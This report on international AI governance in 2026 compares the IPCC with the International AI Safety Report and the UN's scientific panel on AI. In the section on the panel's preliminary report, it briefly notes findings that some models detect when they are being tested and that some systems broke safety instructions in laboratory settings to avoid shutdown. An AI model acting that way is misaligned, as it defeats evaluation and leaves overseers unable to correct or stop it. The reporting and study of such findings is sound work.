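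Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, said that week that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. Some ITU officials had more confidence in technical standards, which companies often follow because doing so makes it easier to sell abroad. The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models in 2025, and a Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn it into a testing system. Stokel-Walker observes that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. Standards could therefore matter for frontier risk, but a standard for measuring a dangerous capability does not require a developer to stop when a model has it.

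The United States is a further obstacle to giving the Dialogue any authority. In New Delhi, its delegation rejected global governance of AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that, before a G20 meeting in September, a White House official said Washington would press other members not to create AI oversight bodies. That position allows a forum where governments talk, but not one that inspects or regulates.

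### What the groups in between did in 2026

The G7 is small and friendly enough to share secrets, but China is not a member. Its leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after Washington had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). They also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" (countries or companies) access to advanced American models for cyber defence. This would restore access for friends of the United States, but it does not address the risk that any of them might misuse the models.

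Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told leaders at the Evian G7 summit, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*). Emmanuel Macron called regulation imperative, though in Paris sixteen months earlier he had promised lighter European rules. The summit still ended without a joint final communiqué, for the second year running. The organisers had given up on one in advance to avoid highlighting the differences between Washington and its allies, according to a Kyodo report cited in Xinhua's *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit* (2026).

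The G20 looks like a better compromise, since it includes the United States, China, the EU and several large developing countries. On 2 September its ministers endorsed an American text called the Carolina Principles at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The principles are non-binding, according to Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. They favour separate rules for each sector, advise against new regulatory bodies for AI and call on governments to weigh the drawbacks of delaying useful products. China and Russia supported them.

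American officials called the support unanimous, but unanimity in the G20 this year may not always include every member. As host, the United States draws up the guest list, and it left South Africa out of a G20 finance meeting where Spain was also absent (iDNES.cz's *Washington doporučil zemím G20 další cla. Zúčastnili se i Musk a Zuckerberg*). In Chapel Hill, Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, warned of recent attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind raised the need for international standards and oversight, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026).

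The G20's leaders were to consider the principles at their December summit in Florida, which had not taken place by 5 December. The ministers' agreement counts against the view that a smaller membership is enough to bring frontier risk back onto the agenda. The G20 includes both leading AI powers and has about a tenth as many members as the UN, yet its ministers agreed to discourage new institutions.

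China has meanwhile started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It proposed the body in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. According to the news site Arab48, the founders also include Brazil, Serbia and ten African states. The body is to be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

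States normally create such an organisation by treaty, so the agreement probably has more legal weight than any summit declaration. But Xinhua reported only the signing, so the agreement may not be in force yet. The reported terms do not include limits on AI systems or inspections of developers. Without the United States and its allies, the organisation would cover only some frontier AI developers. It could still become important for access to AI, because many of its founders want help with AI and have little hope of becoming an American "trusted partner".

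### Proposals to repair the summit series

The summits could combine the two approaches, since a host can hold one meeting for a few governments and another for a hundred at the same summit. Velasco and colleagues set out a plan for this in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, dated January 2025, a month before the Paris summit.

One proposal was to keep advanced AI as the core subject of the summit series, because no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems. Only the leading AI countries would join a first track on the risks and rules of those systems, while many more could join a second track on how AI could serve the public. Members of the first track would choose hosts from competing bids two years in advance, rotating between regions where possible.

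The small secretariat they recommended would work alongside each host's staff. Officials and technical experts would also meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises.

The plan has two weaknesses. It would let the leading AI countries choose the hosts and the main agenda, so developing countries would get a larger meeting without much more power. It would also leave each host with the final say over what its summit produces. A host as determined as France could hold the safety track and still leave frontier risk out of the main text. Publishing a separate statement from that track would reduce this danger, because the host could not drop the subject without the other members noticing.

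### Switzerland's plans for Geneva

The Geneva summit will take place about a month after the UN Dialogue in New York and back to back with the ITU's AI for Good conference. Swiss officials' two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use (NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026)). Safety is back in the official aims, though "safe use" is a broader and milder subject than misuse and loss of control of frontier models.

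| Proposal by Velasco and colleagues | Swiss plans announced so far |
|---|---|
| Core team that continues between summits | A delegate for 2027, and the aim of more stable processes |
| Main track on advanced AI | Two broad priorities |
| Separate membership for the safety track | One summit for governments, companies, scientists and civil society |
| Meetings between summits to check promises | Joint roadmaps meant to last |

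Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reports that Swiss officials say "stable and effective processes" for global talks on AI governance will be a key priority. This priority comes closest to the reform proposals, and it addresses a weakness of the summit series. But a process can be stable and still leave out frontier risk, as the UN's may. The Swiss also want developing countries to take part fully and seek closer links between rule-making, science and practical uses of AI (Keystone-ATS's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*).

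The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to prepare the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. The budget is about 6 million Swiss francs, some of it from sponsors, who are not supposed to gain undue influence (Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*). To save money, there will be no meeting of heads of state and government, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*.

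That last decision could hurt, because Velasco and colleagues credited the attention of national leaders with getting companies and governments to act at the first two summits. It could also help, because governments' most specific promise on frontier risk came from the ministers in Seoul, after the leaders had finished. A quieter meeting in Geneva might be a good place, for example, to settle the details of incident reporting and to extend warnings to countries outside the channel between the United States and China. Switzerland would have to put that on the agenda, and it has not yet announced that it will.

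## The climate panel as a model, and the two scientific bodies AI now has

The governments at Bletchley planned to agree on the science of frontier risk before writing policies. Governments lost interest in the policies at later summits, but the scientific work continued. The International AI Safety Report is now in its second edition, and the UN gained its own scientific panel in 2026. People often call such bodies an "IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and Rishi Sunak named the IPCC as an inspiration in the week before the Bletchley summit. The comparison is only partly right, because governments play a much larger part in the IPCC's reports than in either AI body's.

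### How the IPCC writes a report

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess published climate research. The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. In each assessment cycle it produces three main reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to limit climate change, followed by a synthesis.

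Governments influence what an IPCC report covers before the writing begins. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, governments and some observer organisations nominate experts, who meet to draft an outline. The member governments then decide whether to go ahead and, if so, agree the outline, schedule and budget. De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval* that the outline sets the report's overall narrative.

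Next, governments and observers nominate authors, and a bureau of senior scientists chooses among them. The bureau looks for a range of disciplines and regions, and a mix of new and returning authors. The authors are unpaid. They prioritize peer-reviewed research but may use government and industry reports if they check the quality themselves.

The authors write two full drafts. Any qualified expert can register to comment on the first. Experts and governments comment on the second draft and on an early version of the short summary for policymakers. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and review editors check that they have properly considered the substantive ones. Governments then comment once more on the summary and meet to approve it. When the report comes out, the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies, so outsiders can see who asked for a change and how the authors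 responded.

The 2021 report on the physical science shows how much work this involves. The dates and numbers of authors in the table come from the IPCC's account of how it chose the authors, and the count of comments comes from IPCC (2024).

| Step | Who acts | The 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Nominating authors | Governments, observer organisations, bureau members | September–October 2017 |
| Choosing authors | Bureau | January 2018: 234 people from 64 countries |
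| Review of first draft | Experts | 23,462 comments |
| Review of second draft | Experts and governments | 51,387 comments |
| Final review of the summary | Governments | 3,158 comments |
| Approval | Governments, with the authors present | August 2021 |

The team of 234 includes 36 review editors. According to a diagram by Corinne Beurtey, the team assessed 14,000 publications. The two full drafts drew almost 75,000 comments that needed a written reply, or about 320 for each team member. Beurtey counts 47 governments in the review, less than a quarter of the panel's members, so many governments wait until the approval meeting to give their views or do not give them at all.

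### Approval line by line

The IPCC (2024) uses different terms for how governments endorse each part of a report. Governments *approve* the summary line by line, *adopt* the longer synthesis report section by section, and *accept* the underlying chapters as a whole. Acceptance means that they consider the chapters balanced and comprehensive but have not debated the wording.

The authors attend the approval meeting and check each proposed change against the chapters. A delegate can ask for a clearer or milder sentence, but should not be able to insert a finding that the chapters do not support. Under rules the IPCC (1998) adopted and has since amended, governments must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, the dissenters can have their views recorded. One government therefore has no formal veto over a report, but it has a lot of leverage over others who want a text everybody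 accepts.

The procedure is slow, but a government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it at the next climate negotiation. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (Reuters, 2026) reports that IPCC findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's goal of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C, and that international courts have cited them.

The reports must also be "neutral with respect to policy", which is usually summarized as being relevant to policy without prescribing it. An author can estimate how much warming a given emissions path would cause, or how much changing that path would cost, but cannot tell a government to tax carbon.

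Neutrality is harder to achieve than the rule suggests, because someone has to choose which paths to study. Thiagarajan Jayaraman, who represents India at the IPCC, complains that the models behind the panel's scenarios give too little weight to rich countries' past emissions and poor countries' need to develop. An author could report such models accurately and still present the options in a way that India considers unfair.

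### Words for confidence and likelihood

Phrases such as "probably" and "a real risk" mean different things to different readers, so the IPCC gives its authors a fixed vocabulary. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales.

The confidence scale shows how much the authors trust a finding. They first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, then rate the agreement across the evidence and among experts as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this step, and a confidence level is not a probability.

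The likelihood scale does express probabilities. Authors should use it only where they have high or very high confidence in the estimate.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and authors should pick the wording that tells the reader most. A team with good grounds to put the chance of some change in rainfall at 92 percent would write "very likely". If it had only two studies that contradicted each other, it should write "limited evidence, low agreement", because it could not put a number on the chance. It should not write "about as likely as not", which would mean it knew the probability was somewhere near the middle.

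Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups of experts tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it. They suggested that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them. They also encouraged authors to describe outcomes that are improbable but very harmful or irreversible, since risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. That advice would suit an assessment of frontier risk, where the worst outcomes have the least evidence.

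### Money, members and a missing timetable

The IPCC, which some want to copy for AI, is having the worst period in its history. Its assessment cycles normally last five to seven years. The current one began in July 2023, and governments still have not agreed when its three main reports should appear. Robert Vautard, one of the scientists in charge, said that such decisions usually take minutes.

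Most developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by 2028, in time for that year's UN climate conference to review progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia and India lead a group that wants the reports on impacts and on limiting emissions to come out in 2029. Its members argue that a shorter schedule leaves too little time for review, and that scientists in poorer countries need longer to publish research and take part. Kenya called a slower timetable a "great equaliser", according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025).

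This concern is genuine, but it can't be the only reason for seeking delay, because many of the least developed countries have even fewer scientists and officials to spare and still want the reports early. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed one of the meetings for the Quakers' UN office, thought some objections about capacity hid reasons that governments would not give in public. Several participants pointed out that big oil producers were among the keenest on delay. Russia's economy ministry called this a "deliberate misrepresentation" and replied that tying the reports to a negotiation would threaten the IPCC's independence.

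In October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable for the climate panel's reports, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). They also left the budget unsettled. They resumed online in December and agreed a 2027 budget early on the 4th, but postponed the timetable decision again, to a meeting in Singapore in March (Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026)). Opponents of a 2028 deadline had first wanted a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work. They gave way after China joined the majority, according to a French diplomatic source in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*.

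The IPCC has also lost its largest funder. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, and the list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the IPCC and the UN climate convention. The United States had provided 30 percent of all direct contributions since 1988. The IPCC's trust fund held 17.8 million Swiss francs at the start of 2025, enough for less than two years at the 2027 budget of about 10 million, and contributions were already falling.

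American scientists kept working with the IPCC after their government left. An alliance of ten American institutions, including Yale and Princeton, had registered to nominate authors itself in case the government withdrew. It nominated 282 people, the IPCC chose 64 of them, and philanthropists will pay for their travel (Folhapress' *Filantropias vão bancar cientistas dos EUA após Trump ordenar saída do painel* (2026)). But the donations don't cover scientists at federal agencies, who need their employers' permission, or the technical staff that the US government was supposed to fund for the report on limiting emissions.

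The scientists have kept working while governments argued about when the work should be finished. The dispute is a drawback of giving governments control of the process. Government approval gives the reports much of their authority, but that control also lets a minority of governments hold up a timetable for almost three years.

### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments asked for a report on the "state of the science" of frontier AI. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it and provides the secretariat. Bengio leads a team of independent experts who write the report and have full discretion over its content. An advisory panel comments on their drafts and includes nominees from governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN.

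An interim version of the report appeared on 17 May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, with contributions from 96 experts, followed on 29 January 2025. AI was changing too fast for a yearly report to stay current, so the team began to publish shorter updates between editions. One in October 2025 covered reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and the difficulty of monitoring and controlling them. Another in November covered safeguards. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, less than two weeks before the New Delhi summit, and had more than 100 contributors.

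The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI. It describes what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers and governments can reduce those risks. It groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society, such as dependence on a few suppliers. Like the IPCC's reports, it assesses existing research without recommending particular policies.

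Where experts disagree, the report describes their positions instead of seeking wording that everyone could accept. The first edition, for example, said that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. On the IPCC's scales this would count as low agreement. The description is honest and tells a minister more than an average of the three views would. But it does not help the minister decide which experts to believe, and each government can find a sentence that supports what it already wanted to do.

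The International AI Safety Report also popularised the term "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence of a risk is clear may impose measures that prove useless, but if they wait, they may act too late. This dilemma is a large part of why the report's team publishes so often.

Thirty countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, among them Britain, China and the EU. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back this one. Backing means much less here than approval does at the IPCC, because a government that backs the report and nominates an adviser has not agreed to the individual findings. The American refusal could therefore reduce the report's standing somewhat, but could not block it or change its text.

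### How the UN chose its panel

The UN's panel grew out of a recommendation by an AI advisory body appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres. According to the UN, governments promised in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, to create the panel. They created it on 26 August 2025 through General Assembly resolution 79/325. The panel must produce an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can publish shorter briefs on particular subjects when it sees fit.

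An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to TradeArabia. Guterres proposed 40 of the candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members' three-year terms began on 12 February 2026 (Minkara (2026)).

The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and the other countries have one each. The US government opposed the panel's appointment. All members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside body. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

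The resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain. The panel's members took this to exclude autonomous weapons and the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where armed forces are involved. They could still examine how a terrorist might use a model. The ministers in Seoul had made the same distinction by writing only about "non-state actors".

### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened. In those three months the members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The IPCC's 2021 report on physical science took three and a half years from the selection of its authors to the approval meeting. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, had expected the panel to present its first annual report in July, but the July report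 was preliminary, and the first comprehensive one is due in 2027 (United Nations (2026)).

The text shows signs of haste. Its list of 386 references includes several works twice, among them the International AI Safety Report. More importantly, wide consultation with outside experts was to come after publication, whereas IPCC reports go through two rounds of review beforehand. The text reflects a "broad consensus" of the members, none of whom has to endorse every point.

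The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On one test of PhD-level science, the best models' scores rose from 36 percent in 2023 to about 95 percent, which leaves little room to tell the models apart. Models may also have memorised the answers from their training data, and some can detect when they are being tested. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model will behave in use as it did in the test.

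The members wrote that nobody has reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is accumulating. Some systems broke safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down. The members warned that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", much as governments had warned at Bletchley.

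The panel gave equal attention to the developing countries' concerns. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. Most governments cannot inspect or audit the systems their citizens use, and few have the technical staff to assess a frontier model. The members concluded that the divide is about influence over how companies develop AI as well as access to it. India's supporters made a similar argument for putting access on the agenda. The members also found that adopting AI does little good where the surrounding institutions are weak. In India, an AI tool has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but saving patients' sight depended on a network of clinics to treat them.

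The members said they could not draw confident conclusions in several areas. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but how much this raises the danger of a deliberate pandemic remains poorly understood. The members also found little evidence about which rules work. Daniel Dickinson wrote in *AI explained*, a UN News article, that more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines exist but hardly anyone tests them.

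The panel's members sometimes went beyond description, writing that "proactive investment is needed" in neglected languages and that the global fund for AI proposed by Guterres "may help". Most readers will find these suggestions harmless, but IPCC authors would probably have had to rephrase them as findings about what such investment achieves. Guterres went further at the launch, urging leaders to act together and without delay, but that was his own political appeal as secretary-general, and the panel is not responsible for it.

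### One scientist in both

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and leads its writing team. He has less power on the UN panel, where he is one of 40 members and shares the chair with Ressa, whose work has mostly been about disinformation and press freedom.

The remits overlap a good deal, since both bodies assess the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The UN panel's members call such systems the main topic of their preliminary report, but they cover much more than the Safety Report does, including AI's benefits for health, education and farming, its effects on culture and children, and human rights. Their report would be more useful to a government deciding whether to buy AI tools for its schools. The Safety Report has more room for technical detail about dangerous capabilities and safeguards, so a government would look there first to learn how well developers can stop a model from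 helping with a cyberattack.

The overlap saves work and makes the two bodies less likely to contradict each other outright, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. The UN panel cited the 2026 Safety Report for several of its statements about testing and took the idea of the evidence dilemma from it. When both bodies warn that safety depends on what companies choose to disclose, they are partly repeating the same assessment. The conclusion may well be right, since both rely on many studies by other people, but it would be more convincing if two panels had reached it independently.

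### How far either body resembles the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | A bureau chooses authors whom governments and observers nominate | Britain chose the chair, who leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and writers | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
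| Scope | Climate science, impacts and responses | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Speed | Five to seven years a cycle | About a year between editions, with updates | Annual reports, with briefs; three months for the first text |
| Funding | Voluntary contributions, mainly from governments, and UN parent bodies | British government provides the secretariat | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for the first report |
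| Access to company data | No power to demand it | No power to demand it | No power to demand it |

Like the IPCC, both AI bodies bring together experts from many countries to assess existing research, describe what remains uncertain, and leave policy to governments. The Safety Report is closer to the IPCC in depth and in having advisers and outside reviewers comment on drafts. The UN panel is closer in standing, because the UN General Assembly, which includes all member states, created it and appointed its members for fixed terms. Neither has an open review with published replies to comments, as the IPCC does, though the UN panel could still add one for its 2027 report. The UN panel's summary also lacks a fixed scale for likelihood, so readers have to guess how probable an outcome is when the members write that it "may" happen.

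Despite the apparent similarity in the last row of the table, climate and AI assessments differ in their access to evidence. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's cooperation, whereas the firm that built a frontier model holds much of the best evidence about it. The UN panel's members wrote that government experts mostly receive the test results developers choose to share. An assessment of published research will therefore miss any findings the companies keep private.

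The largest difference from the IPCC is that no government has to approve what either AI body writes. This has protected both from the kind of dispute that has held up the IPCC. The United States refused to back one report and voted against the other body's members, yet both texts appeared on time. But governments can also ignore a text they have not agreed to. Britain, China and the EU backed the Safety Report on 3 February 2026. Eighteen days later, India published a summit declaration that all three supported but that did not take up the report's warnings.

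## Would an IPCC-style body for AI work?

People who want an IPCC for AI expect shared findings to help governments agree. The New Delhi declaration was discouraging for them, but climate assessment took decades to influence policy, so one summit is a weak test of that idea.

### The argument for a shared assessment

The argument has four steps, and any of them could be wrong:

1. Governments disagree about AI partly because they lack shared facts.
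2. Independent experts can establish those facts in time for governments to use them.
3. Governments trust findings that they helped to commission.
4. Governments that accept the same findings can agree more easily on what to do.

Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued for such a body in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), published thirteen days before the Bletchley summit. They wrote that lawmakers lacked the basic understanding of AI they needed before regulating it. They proposed a panel led by computer scientists that would tell lawmakers which models existed, what the models could do and where they might be in three years. They thought the panel would stay impartial because it would not do its own research or propose policies.

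Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out design principles for such a panel. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was one of its seven authors. A plan to study first and regulate later would suit an AI company that wanted to delay regulation, but Amodei has since asked governments for transparency rules, so a wish for delay can't explain all the support for the panel.

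Suleyman and Schmidt borrowed the IPCC's name and its practice of reviewing other people's research, but wanted experts rather than governments in charge. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) wanted one body led by experts and another led by governments. Their paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University. They argued that a shared scientific understanding had been necessary for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though it had never guaranteed cooperation.

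Haas (1992), in the introduction to a collection on experts and international policy, explained how shared knowledge might change what states want. When a problem is technical and its consequences are uncertain, officials may not know what is in their country's interest, so they ask specialists. Haas called a network of such specialists an "epistemic community" if its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a practical aim. If specialists in several countries give their governments the same account, the governments' positions may converge.

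Haas added that how far states follow the experts still depends strongly on the distribution of power between them. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the collection, studied the economists who planned the postwar economy and found that expert agreement was possible only on matters removed from the main political struggles, whereas frontier AI is at the centre of one.

### Do governments lack the facts?

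Most governments have no staff who can assess a frontier model. António Guterres said the UN panel would let every country engage "on an equal footing" whatever its technological capacity, as AP (2026) reported. A health minister in a poor country would benefit from an independent account of what chatbots get wrong, even if the US and Chinese governments learned nothing from it.

A lack of facts does much less to explain why agreement on frontier risk faded. Ministers in Seoul endorsed a description of severe risks, and the Paris statement omitted it nine months later, though nobody had since shown that the risks were smaller.

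If a government underestimates the danger, a convincing assessment could still raise its estimate enough for it to prefer mutual restraint in the racing game described earlier. But restraint also requires trust, which an assessment couldn't provide because trust depends on checking what the other side does.

### Can an assessment keep up with AI?

An IPCC cycle lasts five to seven years. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a study finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If the best system at the start of a five-year cycle can do a task that takes a person one hour, then at the slower rate the best system at the end could do one that takes about 380 hours, or more than nine weeks of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, but even one year at these rates would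 make the tasks three to eight times as long.

In July, the UN panel's members wrote that if the trend continued, AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. By December, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027.

Climate scientists can use a slow process because the physics stays the same between reports. Their 2021 findings on the warming effect of carbon dioxide are still a good guide, but a 2021 statement about what AI cannot do would probably mislead a minister today.

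Some findings about AI stay valid longer than others. For years, companies will probably hold the best evidence about their own models, and most governments will lack the staff to check it. An annual report can cover these findings, while short updates cover new capabilities. The International AI Safety Report already works this way, and the UN panel may issue thematic briefs between its reports.

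The briefs are faster than the annual reports but get less scientific scrutiny, as Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The newest evidence would therefore reach governments with the fewest checks.

### Can the experts see the evidence?

Pouget and colleagues write that companies may keep test results, usage figures, and the harms they have observed to themselves. Researchers also publish much of the best work on AI without peer review because the field moves too fast to wait for it, so the people writing an assessment must check the quality of each study themselves.

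The gap may be widening. The UN panel's members noted that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents most outside researchers from studying the models that developers consider riskiest.

Voluntary disclosure does not solve this problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which records the discussions at a specialist workshop, warns that frontier developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. Suppose a company runs 20 tests for dangerous capabilities, gets three alarming results and publishes only 12 of the reassuring ones. Even experts who review the published tests carefully will reach the wrong conclusion.

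Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that the existence of a trusted panel would create an expectation of openness, so that companies would report to it before any law required them to. Three years later, two panels exist, but both have access only to what companies choose to share.

Pouget and colleagues suggested that companies give their results to a trusted intermediary, which would remove commercial secrets, combine the results and pass them to the scientists. Governments could make reporting mandatory and protect companies from penalties for what they honestly disclosed. Safety institutes are obvious candidates for the intermediary role because some already test unreleased models. Anonymity would be hard to preserve, though, because there are so few frontier developers that a reader could often guess whose model had failed a test.

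Access agreements with regulators might be easier to get than agreements with each company. The EU's AI Office already receives companies' safety frameworks and can request more information. If it could share this information in confidence with the two panels, they would depend less on the companies' goodwill.

### Can the experts agree?

In 2021 the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the climate. AI researchers could not make such a firm statement about loss of control. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first version of Bengio's report, explained that it often gave no confident view because a scientific consensus was "still being forged".

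By Haas's definition, AI researchers do not yet form a single epistemic community. They disagree about causes. Some think more capable systems will tend to escape control, while others see no reason to expect it. They also disagree about evidence. When a model breaks its safety instructions in a laboratory, some take it as a warning and others think the experiment was too artificial to show much. They are more likely to agree on narrower questions, such as how much a model helps a criminal write malicious software.

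But climate science was also less certain at first than it is now. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC expected that it would take a decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally from observations. Governments adopted the UN climate convention only two years later. Uncertain science can therefore support a general treaty, although a costly limit probably needs more certainty.

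The two AI bodies report disagreement, which can be more useful to a government than a forced consensus. Eight out of ten experts might put the chance of some disaster at 0.1 percent, while the other two put it at 20 percent. A report that gave only the majority view would include just the 0.1 percent figure, but the average of all ten estimates is about 4 percent. Neither figure is reliable, and a minister deciding how much to spend on precautions should know about both groups.

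The UN panel's mandate includes recording such disagreements. Yet its co-chair, Maria Ressa, told reporters that members included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule protects the panel from charges of alarmism, but it could leave too little space for a severe risk that only a minority of experts expects.

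*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, organise the consensus instead of governments. Thousands of people who work on current systems attend the conference, so it could settle some technical questions sooner. But governments would have little reason to feel bound by its conclusions, and many of its participants work for AI companies.

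Experts also have to decide which questions to ask. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is partly political, even though the UN panel has a "non-political mandate". Other critics, writing in Tech Policy Press, accept the members' integrity but object that readers cannot tell how the panel chose and ranked its topics. At the IPCC, the choice of topics is also political, but outsiders know who made it because governments agree on each report's outline in advance.

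### Does government approval help?

Pouget and colleagues thought an IPCC-style body for AI would work. In their view, governments that negotiate a scientific text together are more likely to accept it, and their officials build relationships that help in later talks. They recommended that the UN copy the IPCC's negotiation process and take several years over each report.

Critics often complain that the IPCC has understated climate impacts for the sake of compromise. Participants in the workshop on risk modelling made a similar criticism and expected an AI body to face the same pressure. Governments may not deserve all the blame, since scientists can be cautious without outside pressure. But government approval certainly takes time. When a category five hurricane crossed the Caribbean during an IPCC session in 2025, the panel's chair, Jim Skea, reportedly lamented that delegates were "deliberating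 on pronouns and footnotes" (Carbon Brief).

With AI the pressure would be more concentrated, because companies in the United States and China develop nearly all the leading general-purpose models. A harsh finding about those models would reflect badly on American or Chinese industry, and either government could hold up a text that needed everyone's consent.

Approving reports by majority vote would remove the veto. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that would seek consensus on each report but could approve it by a two-thirds majority. But outvoted governments would feel little ownership of the result. If every UN member had a vote, a two-thirds majority would be 129 votes, and the bloc of 134 developing countries could pass a report without a vote from the United States or any EU country.

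Another model is the UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR). Governments supply it with data and comment on its drafts but do not approve them, and the General Assembly acknowledges its reports in a resolution. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has only 31 member countries and does not address the economic benefits of nuclear technology.

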